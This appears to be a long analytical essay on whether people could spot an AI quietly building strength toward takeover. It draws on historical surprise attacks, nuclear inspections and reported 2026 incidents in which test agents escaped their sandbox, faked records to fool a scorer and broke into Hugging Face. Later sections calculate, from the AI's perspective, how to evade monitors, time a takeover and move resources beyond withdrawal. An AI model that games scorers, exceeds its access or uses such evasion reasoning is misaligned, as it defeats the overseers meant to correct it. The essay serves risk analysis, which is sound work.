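In 1944 the Allies could not hide that they meant to invade France, because about one and a half million American soldiers were in Britain. They hid the place and the date instead, partly by making their forces look larger than they were. Their deception plan, Fortitude, included an imaginary army group in south-east England, opposite Calais, under the well-known General Patton. The Allies used dummy landing craft and false radio traffic to make it seem real. Much of the detail came from Juan Pujol García, a Spanish double agent working for Britain, who the Germans believed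 ran spies for them.

The Allies landed about 156,000 soldiers in Normandy on 6 June. Three days later, Pujol told the Germans that the landing was a diversion, and for weeks they kept strong forces near Calais to meet an attack that never came. Before the landing, German intelligence had intercepted a coded broadcast telling the French Resistance that the invasion was imminent. The army near Calais went on alert, but the one in Normandy did not.

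The Allies had a large margin of strength and still achieved surprise, so a big build-up does not always reveal the attacker's plans. Unlike most attackers, they could check whether the Germans believed the deception, because Britain could read many of Germany's secret messages. An AI with access to its opponents' communications could do the same.

### False alarms

Israel's failure to recognise the build-up in 1973 was due more to earlier alarms. Egypt and Syria both attacked on 6 October. By the next morning, Egypt had about 100,000 soldiers across the Suez Canal, while fewer than 500 Israelis held the forts along it. On the Golan Heights, more than 1,200 Syrian tanks faced fewer than 200 Israeli ones.

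King Hussein of Jordan warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in late September 1973. In the first days of October, aerial photographs showed that Egypt had heavily reinforced its forces along the Suez Canal, and the families of Soviet advisers suddenly left Egypt and Syria. But Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could reach Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Egypt had also repeatedly held exercises and call-ups that ended peacefully, and that spring Israel had raised its readiness, at considerable cost, for an attack that did not come.

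Israel's leaders accepted that an attack was coming only when a well-placed Egyptian source warned them the night before, and they began to mobilise the reserves a few hours before it started. Israel recovered and was winning when the fighting stopped less than three weeks later, but about 2,600 of its soldiers had died. The commission of inquiry blamed the intelligence chiefs for holding on to their theory.

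Repeated exercises weaken a warning in a way that arithmetic can show. Suppose that the chance of an attack in a given month is 1 per cent, and that troops mass on the border before 90 per cent of attacks but also in 10 per cent of the months without one. When troops mass, the chance of an attack is then:

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1)

The chance that massing troops signal an attack is about 8 per cent. If the attacker holds more exercises, so that troops mass in 20 per cent of quiet months, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. An observer who then dismisses the sign will be right more than nineteen times in twenty, but will still miss the attack. The sign would have to be 99 times as common before attacks as in quiet months for an attack to be as likely as not. An AI building up strength would benefit in the same way if many other AIs often did odd but harmless things.

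### The invasion that observers read correctly

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, withdrew some of them and returned in greater strength that autumn. Observers could have dismissed the second build-up, as Israel dismissed Egypt's in 1973, but from late 2021 the American government warned its allies and then the public that Russia was planning a full invasion. On 18 February 2022 the American government estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, including Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. Russia called its movements exercises and announced that some units were going home, but American officials said it had added thousands more troops. Russia invaded on 24 February.

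Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, commercial satellite images let anyone see its troops gathering, but governments drew different conclusions. French and German officials largely doubted that Russia would accept the consequences of an invasion, and Ukraine's own leaders played down the danger in public. The Americans, who expected an invasion, had also obtained intelligence about Russia's plans. An investigator trying to find out what an AI was building towards would likewise learn more from its plans or reasoning than from its electricity use.

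The officials who correctly predicted the invasion were mostly wrong about its result. Some expected Kyiv to fall within days, but Russia failed to take it and withdrew from the area after about five weeks. Strength would be even harder to judge in an AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing assessments of what AI systems can do are often inaccurate. People could therefore infer an AI's purpose correctly and still not know how close it was to being able to achieve it.

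Because all four attacks took place, the sample is a poor guide to how often observers misread a build-up. It leaves out build-ups that observers understood in time and whose owners then gave up. The cases do show that an attack can still come as a surprise after a build-up that was enormous, visible for months and clearly identified as the attacker's.

### Declared sites and hidden ones

Nuclear inspectors face a problem closer to that of recognising an AI's build-up, because they look for a dangerous purpose behind equipment that also has peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, sets its numerical goals in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which somebody could make a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly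 enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The agency aims to detect a diversion sooner when the material needs less work before it can go into a weapon. Its goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for such material inside spent reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

A government that wants a bomb can race to produce the material at sites inspectors already know about, or it can build a secret one. In a race, the inspectors would soon see what was happening, and the outcome would depend on whether other countries had time to respond. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to lengthen such a race from two or three months to at least a year. With monthly checks, other countries would have about eleven months to respond to a year-long race, but a two-week race could be over before the next check.

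The IAEA's goals for declared material offer little help at a hidden site, which somebody else usually has to find first. An Iranian opposition group in exile revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, when construction was well under way, and IAEA inspectors first visited it in February 2003. The second plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. Iran declared it in September 2009, a few days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been following it.

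Iran said that Fordow would make fuel for civilian use. The three governments inferred from its size that it had another purpose, since a plant for about 3,000 centrifuges was too small to fuel a power station but large enough to make material for a bomb. Unlike the generals of 1941 and 1973, they could compare the equipment with what the declared purpose required.

An AI's equivalent of a declared nuclear site is its developer's computers, where staff can keep logs and stop a program. A copy running elsewhere under a false name would be closer to Fordow. But nobody knows how many chips or how much money an AI would need to take control, so there is no threshold equivalent to 25 kilograms of uranium-235. An observer could not say that a company had both more than its business needed and enough to be dangerous.

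### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing. The case is the best record so far of how people notice, trace and interpret unauthorised activity by a large group of AIs.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and use security flaws. It ran each agent in a closed environment without internet access. Some tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves.

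The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in six days. The agents reached the internet through flaws in the same service. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

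Hugging Face detected the intrusion quickly. Its security software, which uses AI to sift warning signals, linked several of them, and the company announced the break-in on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose it was. It considered either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Neither was right, because the main model had never left its developer's research systems.

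Defenders also needed AI to understand the attack. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an openly available model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

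At OpenAI, the signs went back more than two months:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to get round their restrictions and begin leaving each other messages | No response on record |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | A team sees an agent using the message board and the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious scanning inside the research network | Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
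| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic makes Artifactory unavailable | Staff find that agents have administrator access, take the service offline and fix the flaws |
| 7–8 July | Security tests resume, and agents set up a new message board | No response on record |
| 19 July | A tool reports unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials | The two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |

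The alert of 27 June shows that people can detect and trace activity without understanding what it means. OpenAI's responders had found the activity, identified the test that produced it and noticed that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but they still judged it safe to let the test run. After the outage, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

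For four days after the disclosure, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose agents had carried it out, while OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving but not what they had attacked. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. Three days later, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected and learned that two of them had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service during its own inquiry.

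### What the agents wanted

Working out the agents' purpose took longer still. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. A month later, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the "flag", the piece of data that proves success, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not earned it. OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, still described the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

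The two accounts overlap, since some agents did look for solutions, but they differ even though the investigators had unusually good evidence. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from their data. Someone investigating a hidden AI would probably see only its outward actions.

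The agents did try to conceal some of their actions. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. However, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool the scorer. The fakes were small tests that a reader could easily spot, and OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors rely on.

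The agents were also wrong to fear the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to evade, and the flag they had worked out on the first evening would have been enough. They instead spent days on elaborate projects, which led to the attack that exposed them. An AI that overestimates its observers may take precautions that make it easier to notice.

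The agents were trying to pass a test, not building up towards control of the world. They wrote openly about their cheating, and there were so many of them, sending so much traffic, that they knocked out the service they depended on. If people needed more than two months to understand agents like these, a careful AI that hid from people would probably have longer. However, OpenAI ran the tests without the monitoring it uses in its products. It later applied one of those monitoring tools, in which a second model reviews risky actions, to some of the recorded runs. The tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, although by then OpenAI was looking for a kind of behaviour it already knew about.

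### Other cases of 2026 and the ones nobody has found

Other discoveries took longer. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, but the company learned of it only in August. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in July that its models had carried out breaches dating back to April. In September, Google confirmed a case from May.

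| Case | Date of the event | Developer's knowledge | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | 26 June | Found 5 July | 9 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Traced 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | Learned in August | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Earliest of Anthropic's breaches | April | Disclosed in July | 2 to 4 months |
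| Google's case | May | Confirmed in September | 3 to 5 months |

For Anthropic and Google, the last column is an upper limit, because a company may know about an incident before disclosing it. In the two cases with the shortest delays, the agents either broke a service or attacked a company with good defences. Where neither happened, the delay was weeks or months, roughly as long as for the spies in Mandiant's figures.

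The table includes only incidents that somebody found, which makes discovery look quicker than it is. Suppose harmful incidents occur at a steady rate for six months and people take a year on average to discover each one. At the end of the six months, they will know about only a fifth of the incidents. These will be the ones discovered soonest, with an average delay of about eight weeks. The delays recorded in 2026 would look much the same whether people had found nearly all the incidents or were still missing most of them.

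The record is also thin for the more ordinary reason that companies don't log incidents systematically. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants the companies to keep systematic logs and investigate the most serious incidents in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether a month without reports means that no incidents occurred or that nobody looked for them.

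### Indicators of loss of control

Intelligence services responded to surprise attacks by deciding in advance what to watch for. During the Cold War, American analysts listed signs that might precede an attack, such as troop deployments and stocks of equipment, and checked events against the lists. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) applied this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation. They define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results.

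They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour that would signal movement towards loss of control if it occurred, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

- Scheming is the secret pursuit of misaligned goals behind an appearance of alignment.
- Manipulation covers the exploitation of vulnerable users, pressure on operators, and cooperation with other AIs to get round human control.
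- Deception means systematically creating false beliefs in people, by false statements or by leaving out what matters.
- Self-preservation includes resisting shutdown, correction or replacement, and concealing errors to avoid them.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition means obtaining tools, access, data or human help beyond what the system has permission to use.
- Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system that performed well in training turns out to have learned a different goal from the intended one.
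- Model and behaviour drift is a gradual loss of alignment while a system is in use.

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the indicator that corresponds most closely to a build-up. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list unexpected network connections and unusual requests for access among its signs, and OpenAI's monitoring tools detected signs of this sort on 27 June and 19 July. But the indicator covers only what an AI takes without permission, so an AI that acquired chips and money through a lawful business would not trigger it.

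All seven indicators had already appeared, in laboratory experiments or in use, when the framework came out. In one case from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss. The assistant was not preparing to seize power. Because such behaviour occurs in systems with no such plan, it is weak evidence that a particular AI has one, just as troops on the canal in 1973 were weak evidence to Israel of a coming attack. An indicator would be stronger evidence if analysts knew how often it appears in systems that are not planning to seize power.

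The framework also has warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any indications, and at level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. At level 4, incidents are widespread, three or more indicators coincide in one case, or there is strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

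The attack on Hugging Face, five months later, fits more than one level of the scale. It began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1. But it also involved unauthorised access, cooperation among AIs against their restrictions and faked records, and it damaged another company's working systems, which suggests level 4. Two analysts could apply the scale to the same facts and reach opposite conclusions about how alarmed to be, just as the American and French governments drew opposite conclusions from the same troops around Ukraine. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say what level the world has reached.

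They also warn that unforeseen capabilities may produce signs nobody has listed, that systems may already be in wide use by the time level 4 is reached, and that AI can act faster than people respond. At Hugging Face, the agents went from one compromised machine to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious signals reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

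## Gaining strength in the open with human approval

Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents because the agents took things nobody had offered them. If people willingly gave an AI computing power, money and machines, these resources could grow in full view, and the AI would have to hide only its aims. Aims are easier to hide because they don't require buildings, electricity or bank accounts.

If an AI can gain strength openly with human approval, much of the conflict between strength and secrecy goes away. People would see the footprint in premise 2 as the growth of a successful product, which it would also be. In the stopping problem, the detection rate h would not rise as the AI grew stronger, because the AI would only have to hide its aim, and gaining strength would not give it more to hide.

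### Christiano's useful systems

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave an early and influential account of how this might happen. He thought catastrophe would probably not take the form of a powerful AI catching its creators by surprise.

Developers train an AI by adjusting it many times and keeping the changes that improve its score. Christiano argued that a system that wanted influence would also score well, because a high score leads people to use an AI more widely. If developers then gave more influence to systems that seemed straightforward, seeming straightforward would become the best way to gain influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would arise by default, though he did not know how often. But because training changes a system gradually, he thought developers might arrive at one that does roughly what they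 want before any system is sophisticated enough to fake it.

Early on, influence-seeking systems would make money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that people would consult them more. Now and then one would fail badly, such as when an automated company ran off with its customers' money. People would know the danger existed but not how large it was, and prevention would be expensive, so they might wait for a clear warning shot. Christiano added that if people were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one.

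Eventually society would depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. The systems would then have less to gain from behaving well. Christiano expected humans to lose control during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It could also happen quietly, when a military leader gave an order and found that the automated forces ignored it.

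The AIs in this story do not need a secret stockpile, or even an agreed plan, because they can all respond to the same crisis. In another part of the essay, the AIs have no hidden aim for an investigator to find. They pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes, until people can no longer steer the result towards what they care about.

Christiano gave an argument and a story but no experiments, and he wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. The early steps in his story are easy to believe because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to take them. The later step, where people lose the ability to recover, is doubtful.

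### Waiting for years and acting in numbers

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that even decades of waiting could matter little to an AI, because it might in effect be immortal. While it waited, it would work its way into energy grids, telecommunications, finance, healthcare and supply chains, and gently influence policy. By the time it was ready to dominate people openly, they would depend on it too much to resist.

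*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, tells a similar story that unfolds over a few years. In its darker ending, Agent-4's developer keeps using it despite evidence that it is misaligned, because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals and wins the trust of officials. The American and Chinese governments, each afraid of the other, let their AIs build up armies of robots. The AIs wait to kill almost everyone until robots can do the work that keeps the machines running. Agent-4 stays in use even though it hides its aims badly, so the story depends as much on people's fear of losing a race as on the AI's skill at deception.

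In another version, the AIs gain strength through large numbers, without superintelligence. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first AI that can do any job a person can do remotely could then run a huge number of copies. One estimate is several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Companies would use them throughout the economy because it was profitable. The AIs would mostly behave well and wait until a takeover seemed likely to succeed, much as people under a hated government avoid doomed revolts but may quickly join an uprising that seems to be winning.

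Even on this account, the AIs could not win from where their owners had put them, because people could shut down or attack the relatively few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would first need some property where they could run machines safely, and people might notice this build-up. Human allies could make the build-up harder to recognise by holding the property in their own names.

### A powerful human partner

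A single ally with enough authority could provide much more. In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, Turchin sums up the pact between an AI and the owner of an AI company as "You make me God and I make you God too." He expects the AI to get rid of its partner eventually, perhaps right after the takeover or millions of years later. He thinks nationalising the company would not help, because the AI would then take over the state and gain access to its nuclear weapons.

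Turchin lists some signs that such a pact has begun. Billionaires tell the public that they want superintelligence, that its risks are small or worth taking, and that rival projects are irresponsible. These signs are weak evidence, since a billionaire who sincerely believed this or only wanted investors would say the same things.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the human side of such a partnership in more detail. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one leader could replace these people. The head of an AI company might also order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until secretly loyal systems were running military robots that had passed their security tests.

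Forethought is mainly concerned with leaders whose AI really does obey them, but it also considers leaders who are wrong about this. A leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and the coup might succeed until the AIs seized power for themselves. Such a leader would gather resources, remove auditors and swear staff to secrecy on the AI's behalf, without knowing its real aims.

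The AI is better off with a human partner who is deceived about its goals than with one who knows them. A partner who knew would want protection against betrayal and might keep a way to shut the AI down. A deceived partner would see less need for such safeguards, but the AI's false loyalty would have to survive whatever tests the partner thought of. Either way, the partner has to hide their own plot from colleagues, courts and rivals, so the AI has to rely on a human who may be worse at keeping secrets than it is.

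None of this has happened, and Forethought stresses that it would take abilities far beyond those of current AI. But it cites "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them, as demonstrations that secret loyalty is possible. Researchers deliberately trained these systems to behave this way, so they are better evidence that a person could plant a hidden loyalty than that one would arise on its own.

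### What people have entrusted to AI so far

Companies that develop AI are among its heaviest users, and they provide the best figures on how much work people already hand over to it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. People were still involved in every area that Anthropic measured.

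Newer reports show the same trend. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes an Anthropic study of its own workforce, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, gives figures on OpenAI's research tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) also reports how long OpenAI's agents work.

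| Measure | Company | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at work at any one time on the most-used internal platform | Anthropic | About 30,000 (August) | – |
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | 26% (August) | Under 1% (February) |
| Hours that agents work for each hour of the staff directing them, in research | Anthropic | 19 (August) | – |
| Agent workdays per researcher per calendar day | OpenAI | 5.7 (October) | About 0.5 (May) |
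| Success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours | OpenAI | 46% (October) | 23% (March) |

These measurements come from the companies themselves. OpenAI warned that part of the rise in its success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. METR provided an outside check on Anthropic by examining its internal data for eleven weeks. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that people remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant.

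Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as without AI, but this is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

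People have also entrusted AI with only a narrow range of work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of what agents do through Anthropic's public interface. Writing code gives an AI some influence over the systems that later run it, but far less control than running a power grid would. The figures are best read as evidence of how quickly companies hand over work once an AI can do it.

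### A small diversion inside heavy use

Heavy legitimate use makes a small amount of illegitimate use harder to find. If 1 per cent of 30,000 agents spent their time on a project of their own, those 300 agents would be using the same machines and tools as the rest.

People cannot watch each agent. At 19 agent hours for every human hour, someone who only checked the agents' work would have about three minutes for each hour of it. The Anthropic study estimated that reading all the output of its interactive Claude sessions could take engineering and research employees 424 hours a week. Christiano said in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. The number of systems is instead growing, and less human labour is going into each deployment.

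Rapid growth also hides a diversion from anyone who looks only at totals. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. If the whole company's use grew at that pace, it would rise by about 1.6 per cent a day, so a diversion of 1 per cent would be smaller than one day's growth. Tracing each job to the person who requested it would work better, though an agent could still do a little extra work inside a requested job.

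Companies therefore rely on AI to monitor AI. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks all of its agents' actions before they take effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or one in 47,000. A separate system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of these go to a human.

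Suppose a hidden project adds 20 transcripts a week to the flagged 100,000. If the system escalated transcripts at random, a human would see one of the 20 in about 1 per cent of weeks, which gives a 40 per cent chance over a year, or a detection rate h of about 0.5 a year. If the system were ten times as likely to escalate these transcripts as an average one, h would be about 5 and the project would seldom stay hidden for six months. If the agents could make the transcripts ten times less likely to be escalated than average, h would fall to about 0.05, and the chance of a human seeing any of them in a year would be 5 per cent. Staying hidden depends less on the volume of work than on whether the AI understands what its monitors find suspicious.

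Christiano argued that automated monitors would face the same pressure to seek influence as the systems they watch. Suppressing influence-seeking systems requires some advantage over them in understanding, so once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the monitors must be AI systems too. The risk is greatest when a company uses a model to monitor other copies of the same model, because the monitor may share whatever aim the agents have.

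### Who can take each resource away

An AI has access to a resource it can use now, and control of one it could keep using against the supplier's wishes. Only control counts as margin, because people would want their resources back if the AI tried to seize power. So for each resource, it matters who can take it away and how fast. The speeds below are rough judgements and assume that people know which AI to cut off.

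| Resource | Who can take it away | How fast at present | What would slow them down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power at the developer | The developer | Hours | A company that cannot work without the AI |
| Rented computing power | The supplier | Days, once it has a reason | Many suppliers in different countries |
| Money | Banks, courts and the legal owner | Hours to days | Spending it on things that are harder to seize |
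| Work inside other companies | Those companies | Weeks to months | No staff left who know the work |
| Power stations, factories and weapons | Operators and governments | Minutes, where manual controls exist | Removal of the manual controls |
| Trust in the AI's advice | Whoever takes the advice | At once | Inability to judge a question without the AI |

By this test, most of what AIs have today is access. Anthropic's 30,000 agents run on the company's internal platform, where its monitor can block their actions. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face. So developers can and sometimes do take resources back.

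Withdrawing approval is becoming harder, however. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. A hypothetical trade is a poor measure of dependence, but a company will hesitate to switch off a tool its staff value this highly.

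Elsewhere, dependence is at an earlier stage. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* summarises interviews at 58 American companies that are Anthropic customers. The most valuable uses of AI almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines, which a company could not reverse quickly. But only two companies said that AI had fully eliminated a role and led to somebody losing a job, so most still employ people who could take the work back. That may change gradually, because about two-thirds said that AI had led them to hire fewer people than they otherwise would have. At Anthropic itself, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. A company that stops training beginners may have nobody who can take over from the AI in fifteen years, even if it never dismisses anyone.

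A calculation shows how much the speed of withdrawal matters. Suppose that people have entrusted the AI in the opening example with the full 300 units, three times its bare minimum. Of these, 200 are computing power at its developer, and once it shows its hand, people take back half of what remains every day. Another 60 are embedded in other companies, which take back half of what remains every 30 days. Nobody can withdraw the last 40. After t days, the AI has:

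200 × 2^(−t) + 60 × 2^(−t/30) + 40

| Days since the AI showed its hand | Units left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 199 |
| 7 | 93 |
| 30 | 70 |

The AI falls below the minimum of 100 units after about five days, so it has a real margin only if it can win sooner. An AI with 150 units that nobody could withdraw would be weaker than this one on the first day but stronger from the third day on. The calculation assumes that people react at once, which favours them, and it leaves out anything the AI might seize during the struggle.

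An AI in this position can look for a very quick plan, or it can first turn some of its access into control, for instance by moving copies of itself or ownership of machines out of its developer's reach. Taking control without permission would again leave traces.

### What waiting costs

Yampolskiy's patient AI would avoid that step by waiting until people could no longer withdraw much. Patience makes a delay less of a drawback for the AI, but it does not reduce the risk of detection. With a constant detection rate of 0.25 a year, the chance of staying hidden for twenty years is less than 1 per cent.

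A constant rate may be too pessimistic for the AI, because discovery in a later year might do it less harm. Suppose that the rate of discoveries that would end its chances starts at 0.25 a year and halves every T years, as people become less able to act on what they find. Adding up the rates over an unlimited time gives a finite total:

0.25 × T / ln 2

If the rate halves every two years (T = 2), the total is about 0.72, and the AI has a 49 per cent chance (e^(−0.72)) of never suffering a fatal discovery. The chance is 70 per cent if the rate halves every year and 16 per cent if it halves every five years. Nearly all the danger comes early, while people can still do without the AI, so waiting decades is a sensible plan for it only if their dependence grows quickly.

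Developers retrain and replace their models, so a patient AI also has to remain the same AI, or at least be sure that its successors want the same thing. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. At a pace of one new model every two months, ten years would bring 60 generations. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing on the hidden aim, the aim would have about a 55 per cent chance of surviving all 60. At 95 per cent per generation, that chance would fall below 5 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure that its aim would survive, the AI would need each handover to work more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

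An AI that did most of the work of designing its successor could deliberately shape the successor's aims, as in Forethought's account of secret loyalties. Figures from OpenAI suggest that this opportunity is still limited. Agents there complete on their own 79 per cent of the tasks that involve monitoring training runs, so AI already helps to oversee the process that produces its successors. But the researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. Those who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

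An AI that waits in the open is also exposed to inspection. An escaped AI chooses where to run, but if an AI works for its developer, the staff have years to test it, read its records and study its internal computations. Better tools may arrive in that time, and the staff can apply them to old records too. Anthropic has said that it will embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees. After a first in-depth, though limited, look inside the company, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If insiders and evaluators can disagree about how much an AI speeds up research, they will probably find it even harder to agree about its aims.

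Other AIs might report it too. An AI that works among thousands of agents from several developers cannot know which of them would pass a suspicious message to a human. It could send no such messages and wait for a public crisis as the signal to act, as in Christiano's story, but it could not be sure that enough others would join it. An AI that acted alone would probably fail and make people more wary.

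### When people give up control themselves

The conflict between strength and secrecy disappears if people voluntarily give up the means of withdrawal before anyone discovers the AI's aim. An electricity company might remove its manual controls to save money, or a government might buy all its military AI from one supplier because it was the best. People would approve each decision for ordinary reasons, so even an observer who saw everything would find no theft. *AI 2027* ends badly in this way, and so would Yampolskiy's scenario.

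The speed of AI progress affects how soon people face such decisions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges the acceleration METR found to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems developing their own successors. Faster research would not by itself put robots in factories or AIs in command of armies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that even self-improving AI could not speed up some things, such as elections. The handover of weapons and infrastructure depends partly on similarly slow institutions.

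If people can still withdraw the resources they have granted, growing in the open only postpones the conflict until the AI takes those resources out of their control. The AI can prepare openly for years and concentrate the risk in that short transfer. Suppose its detection rate during the transfer is 25 a year, a hundred times the 0.25 of the earlier examples. The chance of discovery is then 38 per cent if the transfer takes a week and about 7 per cent if it takes a day, compared with 19 per cent for a ten-month covert build-up at the ordinary rate. Open preparation would therefore be much safer for the AI than a covert build-up if the transfer took a day, but riskier if it took a week.

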